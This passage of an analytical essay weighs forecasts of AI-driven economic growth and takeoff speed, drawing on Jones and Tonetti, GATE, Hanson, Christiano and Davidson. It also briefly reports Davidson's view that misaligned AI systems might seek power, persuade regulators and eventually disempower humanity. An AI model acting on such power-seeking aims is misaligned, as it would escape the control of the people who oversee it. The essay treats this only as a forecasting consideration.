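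In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. He suggests several changes, including a separate stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI. But this stock would enter the model in the same way as other capital, so it would raise growth substantially only if digital workers were good at tasks that other machines do badly, or if they multiplied or improved much faster than other machines.

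Coey also argues that companies will direct research at bottlenecks, because the rewards are greatest there. The Farmall tractor, designed for row crops, came from such research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task they can do. But Jones and Tonetti's estimate of past automation already includes the effect of this incentive, because inventors had it throughout the period studied. Coey's argument therefore holds only if AI makes such research more successful than before.

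Two of his other suggestions could change the results more directly. First, AI might make new ideas easier to find. If φ in the equation for ideas rose from −2 to −1, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 in Jones and Tonetti's first case, enough for growth to explode eventually. Second, AI might help people with the tasks they keep. If people improved at those tasks by 2 per cent a year, instead of the 0.5 per cent that Jones and Tonetti assume, TFP growth would immediately rise by about 1 percentage point, given a capital share of 35 per cent, even if AI replaced no one. That is more than Aghion and Bunel's estimate of AI's total effect.

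Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040 as a result. The post argues that AI systems can now transfer what they learn from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show this. This is a reasonable objection to using past automation rates. The evidence for the 2030 date is much weaker, since it relies partly on extending METR's time horizons from computer work to physical work. Robots also need reliable hardware, and companies would have to build enough of them to replace a large part of the workforce.

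### The case for slow growth

The case for slow growth is compatible with continued AI progress. Jones expects AI to improve greatly, but argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. His examples include self-driving cars, which companies are still introducing more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005. Another example is radiologists, for whom reading scans is only part of the job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more.

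Acemoglu adds that current evidence may overstate later gains. The studies behind his estimate of cost savings cover writing and customer service, where AI can learn from many examples and good work is fairly easy to tell from bad. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on the situation and there may be no objective measure of success. A doctor choosing a treatment, for example, may never learn whether another would have worked better.

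This argument is strongest for the next few years. It cannot support a figure as low as 0.07 points a year for a whole decade, because that figure also depends on the assumptions that AI does not get cheaper and that its abilities stay close to those of the tools tested in the early 2020s. The opposing case is strongest once AI can do nearly all tasks, but it does not show how soon that will be.

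### Have growth and investment followed the forecasts?

World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, so growth would have to be almost eight times as fast to match GATE's default run in 2027. Actual AI investment in 2025 was also far below the model's $25 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment that year and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

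These figures include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out other companies, but correcting for both would not close the gap, because the 2025 figure is only about one sixtieth of GATE's $25 trillion. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, as planned for 2026, it would reach that level about seven years after 2025.

Two of GATE's simplifications help explain the gap. It assumes that AI running on chips can replace people in every task, although Epoch AI acknowledged when announcing the model that many tasks will also need equipment such as robots. GATE's planner also invests for everyone's benefit, while a real company has to earn back what it spends. The gap shows that GATE is wrong about how soon people would pay for AI workers, but it does not disprove the argument that those workers are easy to multiply.

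The data also count against the early part of Jones and Tonetti's faster case, which starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent a year. US income per person has since grown at an average rate much closer to 2 per cent, so the faster growth this case assumes did not begin in 2020.

The lower forecasts are almost impossible to test with economy-wide data. If TFP growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, distinguishing an extra 0.68 points of annual growth from chance would take about 19 years of data, and distinguishing an extra 0.07 points would take more than 1,800 years. In a review of AI and productivity, Syverson (2026) concludes that economy-wide data cannot yet show with certainty whether AI is having any effect.

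Data on software are more suggestive. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) report that producing and using software accounted for about half of US labour productivity growth and about half of its acceleration after 2017. Industries that produce software make up only about 6 per cent of the economy outside farming, but they contributed more than 40 per cent of the acceleration in TFP. The acceleration began years before companies could use today's AI systems, so those systems cannot explain all of it.

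Bontadini and colleagues also look for signs that AI is spreading beyond the companies that make it. They find that its quality-adjusted price is falling fast, which should encourage firms to use more of it. But their preliminary results on how firms respond suggest that many firms have not yet reorganized their work enough, which is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's weak links. This is hard to measure because official statistics usually count a firm's payments for cloud AI as a running cost instead of an investment.

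Some economists are more confident about AI's effect. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Ma in Fortune, noted that output in information and communications technology had risen while employment in the sector fell, and concluded that AI was making a large contribution to productivity growth. But technology companies can produce more per worker because demand for AI is booming, even if AI has not made their customers more productive.

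### More code, but not as many more products

Large gains in one task may raise final output by much less. In software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026). Besides writing code, people have to decide what to build, test it, fix problems and, after the release, find users.

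A wide range of values of σ can produce this result, so it is weaker evidence for a low σ than it looks. Suppose coding becomes 2.8 times as productive, everything else stays the same and releases rise by 30 per cent. For each value of σ, the table shows what share of a release's cost coding must have accounted for, and what would happen if coding improved further.

| σ | Coding's share of costs | Rise in releases if coding doubles again | Rise with unlimited coding |
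|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 34% | 35% |
| 0.61 | 32% | 46% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 55% | Unlimited |

The figures in the last two columns are increases from the level before AI. The 30 per cent rise therefore fits Jones and Tonetti's σ, GATE's σ, and even a σ of 1, at which no task is essential. Further gains in coding would help distinguish between these values. If releases levelled off at about 35 per cent above the pre-AI level while coding kept improving, the low value would be more plausible. Releases might also rise because AI had started to do the testing and planning, so researchers would have to measure those tasks separately.

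He and co-authors found that the number of pull requests, which are program changes submitted for review, doubled at one firm. A pull request is closer to a finished product than a line of code is, but reviewers may reject it, and customers may not notice the change. The doubling fits the optimistic view that AI makes programmers much more productive, but it fits equally well with the view that reviewing and choosing changes will become the next bottleneck.

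### How many firms use AI?

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. That is about 6 percentage points a year, whereas the share of American farms with a tractor rose by about 1 point a year in the 1920s. But starting to use AI is much easier than buying a tractor, and a firm that uses AI for a single task counts as much as one that has reorganized around it.

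Larger firms have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue are expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task without supervision, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. If firms are still reorganizing, as manufacturers were when they first installed electric motors, profits could rise later even if AI does not improve. If tasks that AI cannot do are holding firms back, wider use will add little until AI can do those tasks. Competition could also lead firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, in which case AI would raise output without raising profits.

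## Does gradual automation imply a slow takeoff?

Gradual automation does not by itself imply a slow takeoff, because "gradual" can mean several things, any of which can be true while the others are false. AI might improve without sudden jumps, it might take many years to go from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it, or its effects on the economy might build up over a long time.

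The French AI safety centre CeSIA explains in its textbook that progress can be smooth and still very fast. Davidson gave a 15 per cent chance that takeoff would last less than a year even without any jumps, and a 60 per cent chance that it would last less than five. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a takeoff of about 3 years with his median inputs, half a year with aggressive ones and 16 years with conservative ones, all without a jump. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may take less time than a sudden one, because AI would start contributing to its own development earlier.

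### Christiano's definition

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

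For the research project AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo checked whether growth in output had ever sped up more abruptly than this, with output doubling in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found that the industrial revolution did not meet this test, but that two periods before 3000 BC apparently did. The records for the earlier one are sparse.

Christiano's definition measures effects on the economy, so smooth progress in AI does not guarantee a slow takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI output could grow steadily for years while it was still too small to affect the total. Suppose AI output starts at 0.1 per cent of world output and triples every year, while all other output grows by 3 per cent a year. Total output grows by less than 5 per cent a year for the first three years, then by 8, 16, 37, 78 and 129 per cent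 over the next five.

This takeoff counts as slow because the first four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would count as fast, though AI would progress just as smoothly. The example adds AI output to other output, so it leaves out bottlenecks, which would slow both versions.

In Davidson's slides, the median doubling time for world output falls from 21 years, a decade before AI can readily automate every task, to 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 years with two to go and 0.7 years with one to go. Interpolating between these figures suggests that the first four-year doubling would end at roughly the time the first one-year doubling began, so his forecast is close to Christiano's border between slow and fast takeoff. The forecast assumes that firms use AI as soon as it is available.

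### Capabilities and impact

Davidson drops that assumption when he distinguishes capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI improves around human level) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effects on the world grow). He guesses that the first will take about 3 years and the second about 10.

He holds the second estimate only weakly. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he notes that AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and release them only once they are superhuman, which could make the economic effects very sudden. Such systems might also help overcome obstacles to their use, for example by persuading regulators. If AI systems do not do what people intend, he expects their impact to grow faster than their capabilities, because systems that tried to take power would not wait for firms to adopt them.

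Slow economic effects don't guarantee that AI's other effects will be slow. Davidson gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity. Jones argues that weak links delay the gains from AI but may bring the dangers forward. An AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering would not transform the economy, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

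### Hanson's model

The economist Robin Hanson showed in the 1990s how steady progress in computing could produce a steep change in growth. He announced the first version in September 1998 in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, begins with the formula

Y = A · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · M^0.02,

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. General technology, A, improves by 1 per cent a year, the population grows by 1.5 per cent and computers halve in price every two years, or by 34.7 per cent a year with continuous compounding. Long-run growth is

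(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 per cent a year.

Wages rise with output per person. Meanwhile computers keep getting cheaper, until it pays to build machines that can replace people at any job. Labour's exponent of 0.25 then passes to computers, and growth becomes

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 per cent a year.

The top line becomes five times as large because the economy now relies on workers that get cheaper by a third each year, instead of a population that grows by 1.5 per cent. The bottom line falls by half because people can turn extra output into extra workers. The wage can no longer exceed the cost of a machine that does the same work, so the wage halves every two years.

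If customers insisted on human service in some jobs, so that labour's exponent fell only to 0.05, growth would still be about 31 per cent and wages would rise with output per person. This assumes that σ is 1. If σ were below 1, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, the remaining human jobs would slow growth much more.

In this version, machines become able to replace people in every job at once. Hanson therefore adds a range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year. Machines then go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent in four years.

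Over those four years, the cost of computing falls by three quarters. Output per person rises 2.2-fold, but people do only a third as many kinds of job, so wages fall by about a quarter. People therefore become three times as expensive relative to computers, which is enough to cancel a productivity advantage over computers three times as large as before. The automation rate, x, is about 27 per cent a year, compared with Jones and Tonetti's 1.7 per cent for US business since 1950.

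Even when computers improve equally smoothly, the speed of the change depends on how much people's advantage varies between jobs. If that advantage were 1,000 times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, the same calculation would give about 15 years, and if it were a million times as large, 27 years. Slower growth in output would lengthen all these times.

### Why AI might take over tasks one by one

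History suggests that machines' advantages vary a great deal from task to task. Tractors could plough long before they could cultivate corn, and computers could invert matrices long before they could write an essay. Davidson expects similar differences for AI, which he thinks will do better at tasks where training data is plentiful, checking an answer is easier than finding it, or mistakes do little harm. When he wrote in 2023, trends suggested that language models would need about 10,000 times as much training compute to solve some benchmarks as others, and he expected the range to be even wider for tasks across the whole economy.

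Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff also relies on history. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes it, people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the version that transforms the world, and the worse version is already useful. British output rose smoothly through the industrial revolution. This is good evidence that useful but limited AI will come before transformative AI, but weaker evidence about how long that stage will last, since progress could be smooth even if the stage is short.

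### Why a general system might be different

Davidson guesses that people have automated over 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of 1700. If so, they did it with methods that could never have automated the rest. He notes that AI might likewise automate a fifth of today's tasks over several decades, and that this might feel like ordinary progress.

But people automated those old tasks with many separate inventions. Earlier waves of automation targeted specific, bounded tasks and left judgement to people (Quartz, 2026). A better threshing machine didn't help automate bookkeeping. If one AI system can do both legal research and bookkeeping, an improvement in how reliably it follows instructions could make it cheaper than people at both. We therefore can't use the long intervals between past inventions to estimate how much time would pass between a single system automating one of these tasks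 and the other.

A comparison with chimpanzees suggests the tasks may be close together in the compute they require. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and making an AI model three times as large takes roughly 10 times as much training compute. Davidson says chimpanzees perhaps could not do even a fifth of human tasks, however well evolution had prepared them. If so, a 10-fold increase in compute might take AI from a fifth of tasks to all of them. This is weak evidence, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for useful work, whereas developers train every generation of AI for it.

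Jobs can also change abruptly even when AI takes over tasks gradually. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. A lawyer freed from reviewing routine documents, for example, has more time to understand what the client wants. A worker could become up to ten times as productive, and then lose the job when AI takes over the last tenth.

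### A step in output

Jones and Tonetti assume in their growth accounting that automation is smooth. The productivity of machines and people, wages and the cost of capital all change without jumps, and only a finite number of tasks are at the point of switching from people to machines at any moment. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to TFP in their model.

The release of a general AI system could break both parts of this assumption. AI companies release new systems at intervals, so productivity can jump at many tasks on the same day. Some of those tasks may go straight from too hard for AI to much cheaper with AI than with a worker. A firm then saves the difference in cost as soon as it switches.

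Suppose a new system can do tasks that account for 10 per cent of all costs, at half the cost of workers. With σ at 0.3 and the prices of labour and machines unchanged, output rises by about 6 per cent, equal to nearly five years of TFP growth at the average US rate since 1950. If the system had started at the same cost as workers and become 4.1 per cent more productive each year, like the machine in the threshing example, the same gain would have taken 17 years. Slow adoption would also spread out the gain, to about 0.6 percentage points a year for a decade if a tenth of firms switched each year.

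The step comes from the jump in productivity, not from the number of tasks that switch together. If AI improved continuously and reached the workers' cost at all of these tasks in the same month, there would be no immediate gain. Growth would still speed up, because machines improve faster than people and would now do another 10 per cent of the economy's work. With Jones and Tonetti's gap of 3.6 percentage points between the two rates of improvement, that would add about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth.

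If a step did occur, their method would wrongly attribute the extra TFP growth to machines improving faster at tasks they already did, because it assumes no gains at the moment of switching.

### What evidence would favour each view?

Researchers could compare the cost of completing a fixed list of tasks with AI and with people, and repeat the comparison after every major AI release. If each release lowered AI's costs mainly on a few similar tasks, that would favour a gradual takeover. If costs fell together across unrelated work, such as bookkeeping, legal drafting and scheduling, many tasks would be more likely to switch to AI at around the same time. Researchers could also measure how much firms save when they first hand a task to AI. Savings close to zero would support the smoothness assumption, and savings of half or more would contradict it.

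Another test is whether automation has changed in speed or kind. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson describes a study with Keller Scholl, which assumed that a new kind of automation should change both which jobs are automated and how fast. They found no such revolution, but they wrote before today's AI systems existed, so someone would have to repeat the study to cover them.

Recent evidence is mixed. AI has raised coding activity much more than software releases, which suggests that its advantage varies widely even within one industry. But by Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its research that Claude leads has risen rapidly, as we would expect if many tasks switched from humans to AI at around the same time.

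World output would be a late signal. In the example where AI output triples every year, growth reaches 8 per cent only about two and a half years before the start of the first one-year doubling. Several years of ordinary growth are therefore compatible with either view.
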